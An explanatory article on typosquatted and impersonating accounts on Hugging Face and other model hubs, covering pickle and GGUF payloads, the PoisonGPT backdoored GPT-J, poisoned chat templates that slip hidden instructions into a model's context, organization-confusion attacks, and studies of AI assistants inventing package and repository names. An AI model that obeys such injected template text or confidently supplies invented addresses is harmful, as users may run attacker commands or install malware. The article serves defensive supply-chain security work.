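# Typosquatted and impersonating organizations on Hugging Face and other model hubs

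## How model hubs name, display and deliver models

In *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 demonstration for the company Mithril Security, Huynh and Hardouin describe uploading an altered version of the language model GPT-J-6B to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI. The original came from the research group EleutherAI, and the false name left out only the "h".

Typosquatting is registering a name a few characters away from a known one, so that users mistake it for the original or type it by accident. In the related practice of impersonation squatting, the attacker registers a plausible but false publisher name, such as facebook-llama for meta-llama. Both depend on how sites like Hugging Face name accounts, lay out pages and deliver files to a user's program.

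Hugging Face is a model hub, a website and download service for sharing trained AI models, much as npm and PyPI are for code packages. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions the company's purchase by the chipmaker Nvidia. Hugging Face is the largest model hub and has grown fast. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) put it at just over 60,000 models. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted 752,269 in July 2024, when the next largest hub, Spark NLP, had 41,346 and the Chinese hub ModelScope had 5,749. On 26 November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). The company reported 13 million users for 2025. Thousands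 of new models arrive every day, too many for anyone to review by hand.

### Accounts and addresses

Each model on Hugging Face sits in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. The repository's address is the name of the account, called the namespace, followed by a slash and the name of the repository. For example, openai/privacy-filter is the address of a model from OpenAI. The address looks the same whether the account belongs to one person or is an organization, a shared account under which a lab, company or group publishes.

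Anyone can register a namespace that nobody else holds. Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* explains that a user creates an organization by filling in a form. The verification badge that some accounts display is separate. The hub protects a namespace once someone holds it. According to Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository*, users can manage only the repositories under their own username and those of organizations that have given them write access. Huynh and Hardouin, for example, could not have uploaded their altered model under EleutherAI's real name, because only that group's administrators could upload there.

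The "openai" in openai/privacy-filter shows that someone with write access to the "openai" account put the files there. Users have to find out from another source whether that account belongs to the company OpenAI. The account name also fails to protect users if an attacker steals a member's login or takes over a name that its reputable owner has abandoned.

The second half of a model's address, the repository name, does not guarantee where the model came from. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* tells new users to choose an owner from their own accounts, type a name for the model and add files. Only the whole address has to be unique, so any number of accounts can have a repository with the same name. In the PoisonGPT case, the original model was at EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B and the altered copy was at EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B. After Hugging Face disabled the lookalike, PoisonGPT's makers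 sent readers to mithril-security/gpt-j-6B.

### From the web page to the loaded model

A user looking for GPT-J-6B follows a search result or a link to a repository's page, which shows the address at the top. Most of the page below is the model card, a description that the uploader writes. The hub prompts for a card but does not require one. The page also shows figures such as the number of downloads, and a separate tab lists the files.

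The next steps take a few seconds. JFrog, a software supply-chain company, gives them in a user guide: click "Use this model", pick a library, copy the command and run it. For Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, the central line looks like this:

`AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B")`

The address in quotation marks is all that the program learns about the publisher. From there the download runs without the user:

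1. The library requests the files at that address from the hub and saves them on the user's disk.
2. It reads a configuration file, which gives such things as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary, and from this selects the right architecture, the model's skeleton.
3. It builds the skeleton and fills it with the saved weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.

A checkpoint consists of saved weights and the configuration needed to run them. One architecture can have thousands of checkpoints, and Hugging Face's *Loading models* notes that people use "model" to mean either an architecture or a checkpoint.

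The user sees a publisher's name, perhaps a logo, a model card and some numbers, but the program that loads the model gets only a string of characters and then a set of files. It does not check the card against the weights or the namespace against a list of known labs. If the user copies or types "EleuterAI" instead of "EleutherAI", and somebody has registered the misspelled name and uploaded a model there, the call succeeds without a warning about the spelling.

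By default, the call also fetches the current version. Each change to a repository creates a commit with a hash that identifies that exact version. A user can put this hash in the from_pretrained call to keep getting the same files. Hugging Face recommends this for models that come with their own code, since an uploader can change the code after a user has inspected it. Düzgün found that an account called Mir2k uploaded two models in November 2026 and switched on the harmful part only days later.

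### Which files can run code

Opening a model file can be harmful, even though a model is mostly numbers. The risk depends on the file's format, which the uploader chooses.

**Pickle** is Python's format for saving objects, and for years it was the usual format for model weights. Loading a pickle can run code because the file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that some of these instructions import a Python function and another calls it with arguments supplied by the file. An attacker can insert a command before the real contents. In Hugging Face's harmless example, opening the file prints a taunt and then returns the expected data. If the command printed nothing, the victim would have no reason to suspect it.

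Hugging Face lists the imports it finds in each pickle file and highlights suspicious ones, but it describes this check as "not 100% foolproof". A program that loads pickle files can also refuse any import that is not on an approved list. Trail of Bits built a tool to do this, and its *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still describes pickle files as a pervasive problem.

**Safetensors** is Hugging Face's replacement for pickle. A file consists of a short text header that lists the arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Loading it runs no code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that outside auditors found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. Safetensors has since become the hub's default format, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining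 the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), and from_pretrained loads the safetensors weights if the repository has them. However, an uploader can leave them out and supply a pickle file instead.

**GGUF** packs a model into a single file, with descriptive metadata first and the weights after it, often in a compressed form that fits on a personal computer. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read it. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives the number of repositories with GGUF files in Düzgün's scan as 226,310, or about 7 percent of the total. The format gives a file no way to start a program on the machine when it loads, and Zhao and colleagues classed it as secure in 2024. That verdict now looks a little generous. The programs that read GGUF ignore anything after the last of the weights, so an attacker can store an entire Windows program there.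 It lies inert until something else starts it. (The safetensors loader rejects a file with surplus data of this sort.)

**Chat templates** are the other reason for caution with GGUF. A language model reads one continuous text, and a chat template is the small script that turns a conversation into that text and marks where each speaker's turn begins. The markers vary between models, so each chat model normally comes with its own template. NobodyWho, a project for running models locally, shows this variation with Google's Gemma 4 and LFM2. GGUF files store the template in their metadata, while repositories with safetensors or pickle weights store it in a separate text file.

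The chat template runs before every reply. Düzgün points out that the C++ programs that read GGUF run it in a restricted engine without Python, where the usual tricks for reaching the operating system do not work. But a template can still add text to the conversation that never shows up in the chat window. The added text might be an instruction to the model to begin each answer with a command for the user to copy and run.

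**trust_remote_code** is an option in the from_pretrained call that, when switched on, lets Python files from the repository run on the user's machine. It allows a research group that invents a new type of layer to supply the code that computes it, so that users don't each have to write it themselves. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found around 45,000 repositories with such code across five hubs. The code runs with the same privileges as any other program the user starts, so it can read files and send them elsewhere.

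Reputable models use the option too, such as DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which Siddiq and colleagues give as an example. A user who has loaded a few models like it will not be surprised to have to grant the same permission for the next one. The "malicious fork", one of the attack scenarios Siddiq and colleagues describe, relies on this. An attacker copies a harmless model, alters its Python files and uploads the result to another account as an improved or compatible version.

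With the option off, the library is not supposed to run a repository's Python code. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports that most of the library's loading functions check the option before fetching such files. Two flaws from 2026 bypassed this protection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes one, in every version of Transformers before 5.3.0, where a crafted configuration file could make an ordinary from_pretrained call download and run an attacker's code. Rapid7, a security company, lists another in version 5.2.0, where a setting in the repository's configuration overrode the user's explicit choice to keep the option off for a model type named LightGlue. Keeping the library up to date therefore matters as well as turning the option off.

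### Backdoors and malware

A harmful repository can do damage in two quite different ways, and news reports tend to run them together.

Malware on a model hub is an ordinary malicious program distributed with a model. It sits in a pickle, in a Python file or in spare space at the end of a GGUF file. It targets the user's computer and does not need a working model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that JFrog uncovered, in which a new account published a supposed Llama model whose files were a credential-stealing program. If a user had enabled trust_remote_code, the theft began before the library read any weights. The account published a second fake about five hours afterwards, this time without any weights in it. Loading such a repository is enough to make someone a victim, even if they never type a question.

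A backdoor is a hidden change to a model's weights that makes it misbehave on inputs the attacker has chosen and work normally on everything else. PoisonGPT, for example, gave a false answer about the first moon landing. Jiang and colleagues describe such models as doing well on benchmarks and badly on the attacker's inputs. The harm falls on whoever relies on the answers, which may be a school or a company's customers who have never heard of the hub.

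Malicious code and backdoored weights require different precautions. The Safetensors format prevents a weights file from running code, but the file can still contain backdoored weights, which an antivirus scan will not detect because they contain no malicious program. Testing the model's answers will not reveal credential-stealing code in a Python file. Poisoned chat templates fit neither category well, since they change what the model writes without changing its weights.

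### Legitimate copies from other publishers

Users can't treat every copy of a model outside the lab's own account as suspect, because the hub exists largely for reuse, and most reuse produces a new repository under another name.

Much of this reworking is fine-tuning or quantization. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, for instance to adapt a general model to legal documents. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which can make a large model small enough to fit on a laptop but somewhat less accurate. When Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for their 2023 study, most were fine-tuning existing models, and one described using quantized models.

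According to Hugging Face's 2026 report on open models, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives on the hub and Google's had 82,506. Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. The third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds and versions ready for fine-tuning.

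The best or only GGUF copy of a well-known model may well come from an account like Unsloth's, so an unfamiliar namespace in front of a familiar model name is normal on the hub and only weak evidence of anything wrong. Unsloth publishes its versions of other companies' models under its own name, while an impostor repository presents itself as the other company's own release.

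## Names that resemble a known lab's

An attacker who wants to impersonate EleutherAI or OpenAI cannot use the lab's account name, because the lab already holds it. The attacker has to register a similar name and hope that users don't notice the difference or don't know which name is right.

*Detecting Active and Stealthy Typosquatting Threats in Package Registries* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025), which describes the ConfuGuard detector, lists 14 ways of making a false name. Twelve come from earlier work by Neupane and colleagues on software packages, the bundles of reusable code that programmers install from registries such as PyPI and npm. The paper adds two for registries where a name has more than one part. Many of the best-documented examples are still packages, because people have been squatting on package names since at least 2016.

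### How attackers make a false name

The simplest way to imitate a name is to change a letter or two, as in EleuterAI, which drops the "h" from EleutherAI. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) matches 143 confirmed fakes to the names they imitated. The most frequent target is requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. Its imitators include requets (a letter dropped), rrequests (a letter doubled), reqeusts (two letters swapped) and requezts (s replaced by z, a neighboring key).

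Other changes are hard to see. In many fonts a capital I, a small l and the digit 1 are nearly identical, so Iodash, spelled with a capital i, looks like the JavaScript package lodash in most terminals. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, Adrian Wood, a security researcher who writes as 5stars217 and has used malicious models in authorised attack tests, criticises Hugging Face's typeface for making 1, l and i hard to distinguish. Wood rates this as a small bonus for the attacker. It adds to the larger difficulty users have in telling accounts apart in an industry that changes so quickly.

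Hyphens are easy to forget. In 2017 an attacker published crossenv on npm, imitating the popular build tool cross-env, and more than 700 machines downloaded the fake before anyone caught it. PyPI treats my-package, my_package and my.package as one name, but npm does not. A hyphen can also replace the slash in a two-part name, as in Jiang and colleagues' example of @cicada/render becoming cicada-render.

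An attacker can also add a word to a known name, as in lodash-utils or python3-dateutil, which makes the result look like an official extension. Such a name hardly stands out on a model hub, because model names already include the family, size, training method and file format. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, finds that small changes to a name are part of the normal convention. Meta's Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-70b, for example, differ by one character. The study concludes that detectors built for packages, which treat a small change as a warning sign, will miss some attacks on models.

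Unlike these tricks, impersonation squatting, the first of the two techniques that Jiang and colleagues added, requires a two-part address. The false name facebook-llama, for example, is a plausible substitute for meta-llama because Meta was called Facebook until 2021 and still has an account named "facebook" on the hub. Other real accounts also combine the names of a company and a model family, such as google-bert, which hosts Google's language model BERT. Someone who knows a fair amount about the field could guess facebook-llama before meta-llama.

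Their other addition, compound squatting, combines several changes across both parts of the name. For instance, @typescript_eslinter/eslint imitates the npm package @typescript-eslint/eslint-plugin by changing a hyphen to an underscore, adding two letters and dropping a word.

Some attackers choose an account name that suggests a known lab without imitating the lab's actual account name. In May 2026 the account Open-OSS published a fake of OpenAI's Privacy Filter at Open-OSS/privacy-filter, copying the second half of the real address, openai/privacy-filter. "OSS" is a common abbreviation for open-source software, and OpenAI uses it in the name of its gpt-oss models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls this typosquatting, which is a loose use of the term because someone trying to type "openai" would not enter "Open-OSS" by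 accident.

The same investigation led to an account named anthfu, which had uploaded malicious code under names like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the account name has no connection with DeepSeek. In autumn 2026, Pluto Security uncovered a campaign that also didn't rely on a similar account name, in which an attacker passed off cryptocurrency miners as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, according to Antipov (2026), *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, a Russian news report on the research. Pluto's researchers caution that downloads are not the same as infected servers.

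### Why a two-part address gives an attacker more room

A PyPI package has a one-part name, such as requests, that only one project can hold, so an attacker has to alter the only string the user reads. On Hugging Face, an attacker can copy the model's name exactly and change only the account name, which leaves the longer and more informative half of the address correct.

A two-part address also allows more fakes than a one-part name. Suppose an attacker can think of ten convincing variants of any name. A one-part name then has ten possible fakes. For a two-part address, the attacker can combine each of ten false account names with the real model name or any of its ten variants, which gives 10 × 11 = 110. Jiang and colleagues call this "a larger naming surface".

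Users also tend to remember a project's name but not its owner's. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* about the code-sharing site GitHub, where addresses have the same owner/name form. The two names may be unrelated. The popular project librepods, which supports Apple's AirPods on other companies' devices, belongs to an account named kavishdevar. A user who searches for "privacy-filter" or "qwen2" may likewise not know which account is the right one.

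### Edit distance

Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the usual measure of how close two names are. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other. The distance from EleutherAI to EleuterAI is 1, because the only change is deleting the "h". Ignoring capitals, the distance from openai to open-oss is 4, because "a" is replaced with a hyphen, "i" is replaced with "o", and "s" is inserted twice.

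For longer changes it is less obvious which route is the shortest. A computer finds it by filling in a grid. Each cell holds the distance between the first *i* letters of one word and the first *j* letters of the other, and its value comes from three neighbours that are already filled in:

D(i, j) = the smallest of

- D(i − 1, j) + 1, for deleting a letter
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, for inserting a letter
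- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two letters differ, for keeping or replacing a letter

For "meta" and "facebook" the grid looks like this:

| | start | f | a | c | e | b | o | o | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| **m** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| **e** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| **t** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
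| **a** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The distance is 7, shown in the bottom right corner. One way to make the change in 7 edits is to insert "f" and "a", replace "m" with "c", keep the "e", replace "t" with "b" and "a" with "o", and insert "o" and "k". The distance from meta-llama to facebook-llama is also 7, because the shared ending needs no edits.

Damerau-Levenshtein distance, a common variant of Levenshtein distance, counts swapping two neighbouring letters as one change. The distance between "reqeusts" and "requests" is therefore 1, compared with 2 under plain Levenshtein distance.

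Edit distance is good at finding names like EleuterAI. It is a poor guide to which names will fool people, as a few comparisons show (all ignore capitals):

| Real name | Other name | Edits | What the other name is |
|---|---|---|---|
| eleutherai | eleuterai | 1 | Account in the PoisonGPT demonstration |
| openai | openbmb | 3 | A genuine developer of AI models |
| openai | open-oss | 4 | Account that published the fake Privacy Filter |
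| openai | google | 6 | A genuine developer of AI models |
| meta | facebook | 7 | The same company's former name |
| qwen | menxiangyu | 9 | Account that published fake Qwen2 models |

OpenBMB, which makes the speech model VoxCPM, is closer in spelling to "openai" than the malicious Open-OSS is, so a filter loose enough to catch Open-OSS would also flag OpenBMB. Because the measure compares letters and not meanings, it also places "google" closer to "openai" than "facebook" is to "meta", although no one would take Google for OpenAI and many people would accept Facebook as Meta.

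Names that differ more from the real one can be more convincing. A careful reader can spot the missing "h" in "EleuterAI", but "facebook-llama" contains no misspelling and names the right company. Small changes don't account for all typosquatted packages either. When PyPI's developers considered blocking names too similar to popular ones, they looked at 40 past typosquats and found that 22 were more than two edits away from their targets.

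### Typing slips and mistaken beliefs

False names exploit either a typing slip, where the user knows the right name but enters it incorrectly, or a mistaken belief, where the user enters the name they intended but is wrong about who owns it.

Typos are common enough to matter, at least for software. In 2016 the student Nikolai Tschacher uploaded packages with slightly misspelled names to three registries for his bachelor's thesis. More than 17,000 machines ran the code, half of them with administrator rights. A Ruby package named "bundle", which exists only to redirect people who meant to type "bundler", has 8 million downloads. People also mistype account names. Researchers at Orca Security registered lookalikes of GitHub accounts that supply ready-made steps for automated builds, such as "circelci" for "circleci". They found 158 repositories that already pointed to one of the lookalikes,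 "action" instead of "actions".

Huynh and Hardouin wrote that defending against their false EleuterAI account "isn't difficult as it relies on a user error (forgetting the 'h')".

Users can avoid typing slips by copying the address from the lab's own website, and a hub can work out in advance which names to watch. If names can use 26 letters, ten digits and the hyphen, 767 strings can be made from "EleutherAI" by inserting, deleting or replacing one character. Swapping neighbouring letters adds nine more. Checking every new account against lists like this for a few hundred well-known labs takes little computation, and npm already blocks new package names that are too close to popular ones. Deciding what to do with innocent matches is harder. *Typosquatting in package managers* notes that blocking "request" because "requests" exists would annoy legitimate authors.

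The same check would help users who never type the address, which probably includes most people on Hugging Face, since the page offers a command to copy. Someone might follow a link to EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B without noticing the missing "h". That name is one edit away from the real one, so it is still on the list.

Careful typing does not protect a user who mistakes facebook-llama for Meta's account, because retyping or copying the address leads to the same place. No list of near misses will include the name, because there is no limit to the number of phrases that might plausibly belong to a company, and a real research group or fan community could want many of them. Limiting who can upload to the real account does not help either, since the attacker uses a different one. The user needs to know which account Meta uses, and the address does not provide that information.

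Calling this second kind of mistake "user error" is also harsh. Meta publishes under both "facebook" and "meta-llama", so a newcomer cannot tell from the names alone that an account called "facebook-llama" would be fake.

### Wrong addresses from AI assistants

People increasingly ask an AI assistant to write or run the command that loads a model. Language models sometimes invent names, so the assistant itself can get the lab's name wrong.

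In an early test, *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave language models a task, such as turning recorded speech into text, and asked for the line of code that would load a suitable model from a particular hub. A call counted as invented if it matched nothing in the paper's catalogue of that hub. OpenAI's GPT-4 invented 36.55 percent of its calls for TorchHub and 78.65 percent for TensorFlow Hub. The second figure may be somewhat too high, since the catalogue left out models with little documentation and calls to those would have counted as invented. When the prompt included the correct catalogue entry, the rates fell to 0.53 and 37.95 percent.

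The test is less informative about Hugging Face. The catalogue held only 925 of the hub's roughly 200,000 models, so for GPT-4 and the other general-purpose models, Patil and colleagues checked only whether the answer fell in the right task category. They do report a common mistake relevant to false addresses, in which the models put arbitrary GitHub repository names into the from_pretrained call.

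In 2026, Spira and colleagues tested six models newer than GPT-4, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on GitHub addresses rather than model hubs. For each project, they gave each model only the project's name and asked 100 times for the command to download it. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9 percent of answers about five famous projects from 2013 to 2018, and in 92.4 percent of answers about ten popular projects from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the recent projects, with 72.3 percent of its answers wrong, and two Gemini models were wrong every time. In 27 percent of the answers about recent projects, the named owner did not exist, so anyone could have registered that name.

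Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data. The data covered projects that existed before training ended, so the models' answers about newer projects were guesses. The same could easily happen on a model hub, where demand for a new release peaks in its first days, before any assistant has been trained on it.

The 92.4 percent figure probably overstates the danger for well-known labs, though. Many GitHub projects belong to individuals with unguessable account names, whereas a lab's account name is usually related to the lab's name. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results hint at this difference. It always named the wrong owner for nine of the ten recent projects, but it named the right owner of OpenBMB's VoxCPM in 35 percent of answers. OpenBMB had released other models with "CPM" in their names, which may have made the owner easier to guess.

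The coding assistant Cursor CLI got 93.4 percent of addresses right when it searched the web first, and 0.9 percent when it did not. Whether it searched depended on the underlying model and the wording of the request, in ways a user would have no reason to expect. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 nearly always searched when told simply to clone a project, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But Sonnet searched in 80 percent of runs when asked to print the command for cloning librepods, and GPT-5.2 in none.

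Invented software package names have become fairly rare but still occur. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages the models referred to did not exist. All five had 104 invented names in common, so registering one of them could catch users of several companies' assistants. Within six months, someone had registered about 1 percent of the invented names, at least one of them with malware.

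Models can do much worse when asked directly about a package that does not exist. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models accepted a request for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a nonexistent npm package. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest error rate in the study, described another nonexistent package, @secure-io/sanitize, as a Microsoft product. Attributing an unknown package to Microsoft gives a developer less reason to look it up.

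## Organizations registered in a company's name by outsiders

The false names described so far all differ from the real ones because the real labs already hold their own names. But many companies have never opened a Hugging Face account, so an outsider can register their exact names, a practice called name squatting.

If the company has no account of its own, a filter that looks for names similar to existing ones has no real account to compare the new name with. Careful users have much the same problem, because the address contains no misspelling and a search for the company's account finds the squatter's.

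Hugging Face largely takes registrants at their word. Under its *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who opens an account for an organization "represents" that they have the authority to act for it, but the hub does not ask for proof.

In *Organization Verification*, a thread that the user abdusahmbzuai started on Hugging Face's forum, someone apparently from Jina AI complains that outsiders have registered the company's name and are using its logos. A staff member replies that the company could open a new account under another name, such as jinaai, and ask for a verification badge. That would leave the squatter with the more obvious name, jina-ai. The staff member also suggests that Hugging Face could ask the holder of jina-ai to hand it over, or the company could complain to the legal department.

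The person complaining had also asked how the account passed verification, but it had never been verified and carried no badge. If someone from the company can mistake an unverified account for a verified one, a stranger looking for a model can too.

Hugging Face checks identity when someone wants to take over an existing organization. In another forum thread, thomlake, an employee of the job site Indeed, asks for control of the company's account because both of its administrators have left. Staff reply that the email domain has to match the organization's, then handle the request manually. The company has to prove its identity to recover its name, while the first person to register the name only had to fill in a form. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found that anyone can register the name of a deleted account.

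### What Protect AI found in 2024

The security company Protect AI found squatted names while scanning more than 500,000 models on Hugging Face. Its *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* lists Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe among the companies affected, and reports that several of the accounts hosted models with malicious code. Protect AI counts similar names as well as exact ones, and its Facebook example is the made-up name facebook-llama.

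One of the two repositories it describes in detail is alshaya/mobilenet, which posed as a release from the Alshaya Group, a multinational retailer. MobileNet is a small image-recognition model. The repository's file, mobilenet.pth, was a pickle with an added instruction that collected the machine's environment variables and sent them to an outside server when a user loaded the file. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep passwords and keys to paid services in them.

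Hugging Face's scan showed no warning for the file, but Protect AI's free scanner, ModelScan, flagged it for containing "exec", a Python function that runs text as code. This technique is well known, so Hugging Face's failure to flag it was serious.

The other example, facebook-llama/custom_code, relied on trust_remote_code. Its Python files contacted an outside server when someone used the model with that option on.

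OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository*, a summary of a Forbes report, describes the model uploaded by the false 23andMe account. According to Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, users had downloaded the model thousands of times before anyone spotted the code inside, which searched for passwords to Amazon's cloud service. Hugging Face deleted the model after a warning and later added Protect AI's scanner to the hub, so that users see the scan results before they download a file.

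Protect AI sells a product that screens models, so it has an interest in making the hub look dangerous, but its examples are specific enough to take seriously. Hugging Face told Forbes that it had been verifying the profiles of big companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia since 2022. Protect AI answers that people easily overlook a missing verification badge on a web page, and that a program loading the model gets no sign of whether the publisher has one.

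### Organization confusion

These squatters depend on someone downloading their files. Adrian Wood, the security researcher from the previous section, found that a squatter can also use a company's name to obtain the company's own models.

Wood, writing as 5stars217 (2023), had planned something more ordinary. He would register the names of companies that had no account, and the names would lend credibility to the malicious models he uploaded there. He was working on authorised attack tests and on bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. Very quickly, engineers from the companies began asking to join his organizations. He calls the resulting attack organization confusion, and it runs as follows:

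1. An outsider registers the company's name. The outsider's email address can come from any domain.
2. Employees join. The owner can invite them at their work addresses, and the email comes from Hugging Face, which makes it look official. Employees also find the account by themselves and ask to join.
3. The owner lets them in and gives them permission to upload.
4. The employees upload models, to public or private repositories.
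5. The owner, as administrator, can now read all of these models and replace them.

A model in a private repository is visible only to the organization's members, who include the impostor running the account.

Wood's organizations had no verification badge, and as far as he could tell this did not change how people behaved. For most of the time he was doing this, he had not noticed that badges existed.

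MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the episode as a case study and follows it through to its possible consequences. Access to the private models is already harmful, since a company may have spent a great deal on training them. The attacker can then hide a program in one of the models and put the altered version back in the same repository. The next employee who loads it starts the program, which gives the attacker remote control of that machine. From there the attacker can look for passwords and for other models, and can edit a model so that it gives false answers. (Wood showed this last step by teaching a copy of Llama 2 that the capital of Australia is Sydney.)

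The altered model keeps working, so its users have little reason to inspect it. One company detected an early version of Wood's program. Its investigator thought the activity was probably normal for machine-learning training and suggested asking the team to confirm, and the matter went no further.

In this attack, the victims supply a model that their colleagues already know and use, so the attacker doesn't need a convincing page or a reason for strangers to choose a copy over the original, as an ordinary impostor does. 5stars217 considers this the most effective way he has found to get a malicious model in front of people. It probably reaches fewer people than a fake of a famous release, but they work at the company the attacker is targeting, often on machines with access to its private data.

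The usual advice to check the publisher also fails here, because a colleague who checks the address finds the one their own team gave them. A commit hash would help if someone had recorded it before the tampering. If the owner had since deleted that version, loading it would fail, and the team would at least notice.

The evidence for this is mostly Wood's own account. He reports that it happened repeatedly, with different organizations, but doesn't say how many companies or employees were involved. Dark Reading's *ML Model Repositories* bases the same account on an interview with him, so it isn't independent evidence. The account is still plausible, because an employee who searches the hub for their employer and finds a page with the right name has no obvious reason to suspect that a stranger owns it.

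### Wood's proposed fixes

Wood has suggested several ways for Hugging Face to make the attack harder. The strictest is to require anyone who registers an organization in a company's name to provide an email address at that company's domain. This would have stopped Wood, who had no such addresses.

Hugging Face had apparently not adopted this rule by May 2026, since its documentation from that month mentions no such requirement. An organization can choose to set an email domain, but the purpose is to let people with matching addresses join without an invitation. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* describes a stricter version for paying customers, in which an administrator approves those new members and the organization's page gets a verified badge. These features help only companies that have already claimed their names on the hub.

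A domain requirement for every organization could shut out student groups and hobbyists, who often have no domain of their own and are part of the hub's intended audience. Hugging Face could limit the requirement to names that match well-known companies, but someone would still have to decide cases where an outsider has a legitimate reason to use the name. Alshaya, for example, is also a surname.

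Wood's second proposal is to show recipients which user sent an invitation. An engineer might hesitate to accept one from an unknown person with a Gmail address. Hugging Face's documentation describes sending email invitations in bulk but doesn't specify whether recipients see who sent them. This change would not affect people who join without an invitation. The employees who surprised Wood found the page and asked to join, and organizations can still accept such requests.

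The remaining idea is to link accounts that someone opens in the same browser session. Wood admits that he and his peers get lazy about keeping their squatted organizations apart, and he reports seeing the same carelessness in real attacks at his employer, the file-storage company Dropbox. Someone who registers organizations in the names of a retailer, a hotel chain and a phone company in one afternoon should stand out. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) for June mentions neither session linking nor any change to invitations. The omission is weak evidence that Hugging Face has done neither, since a hub has good reason to keep quiet about how it detects abuse. Linking sessions would not inconvenience honest users, though a careful attacker could avoid detection by using separate ones.

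### Criminals or security testers

Wood, a tester himself, suspected in 2024 that many of the other people uploading malicious models were also testers. 5stars217 attributes "a lot of" them to bounty hunters and red teams, the specialists companies hire to attack their own systems. Wood had recognised some of his own code in articles about newly discovered threats.

Protect AI's findings fit this view better than its tone suggests. According to Wood's 2023 account, bounty hunters can collect environment variables to prove that an attack worked. alshaya/mobilenet collected these variables. The choice of companies also suggests bounty hunting, since few people would look to a hotel chain for an AI model, but someone seeking a bounty from Hyatt would have good reason to register its name. None of this identifies the uploaders, and a criminal could want the same data.

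Larger scans also found many uploads made for testing. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among about 706,000 in 2024, and when they reviewed the code by hand, some of it was harmless demonstrations by researchers. The intent was less clear in other cases. An account called star23 had published ten models labelled "for research use", with warnings not to download them, yet the models opened connections that would let someone in Sri Lanka, Germany or Poland control the user's machine. One dataset on the hub appears to have been criminal, since it contained code that stole passwords from the Chrome browser.

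The newest figures come from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), which presents a detector that runs each model and watches what it does to the computer. Among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, the detector found 41 malicious ones, two of which Ali and Case class as real-world malware. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two they class as real-world malware. These four cases make up just under 3 percent of the 146 malicious models.

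Testers did not necessarily upload the other 142. The detector reports a model only if it does something harmful, such as starting a command shell or contacting an outside server, and both testers and criminals upload models that do these things. Real cases can also look like tests. The two from the spring, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model and cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, both had "test" in their addresses. The first, which would have given its owner control of the user's machine, was downloaded 108 times in three days.

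Some uploads look like experiments. In an older collection of 84 files labelled malicious, Ali and Case found that 16 only printed text and four wrote harmless files with names like YOUAREHACKED.txt, an announcement that would gain a thief nothing.

Wood was probably right about the number of uploads in 2024, although nobody has measured the share. But that number doesn't reflect the danger in 2026, because the cryptocurrency miners disguised as Qwen2 and the fake Privacy Filter from Open-OSS were criminal campaigns, and a single repository of that kind can reach more people than dozens of forgotten experiments. Wood also expected serious attackers to take over popular accounts and replace their models, as had happened on npm, but Open-OSS succeeded with its own account under a plausible name.

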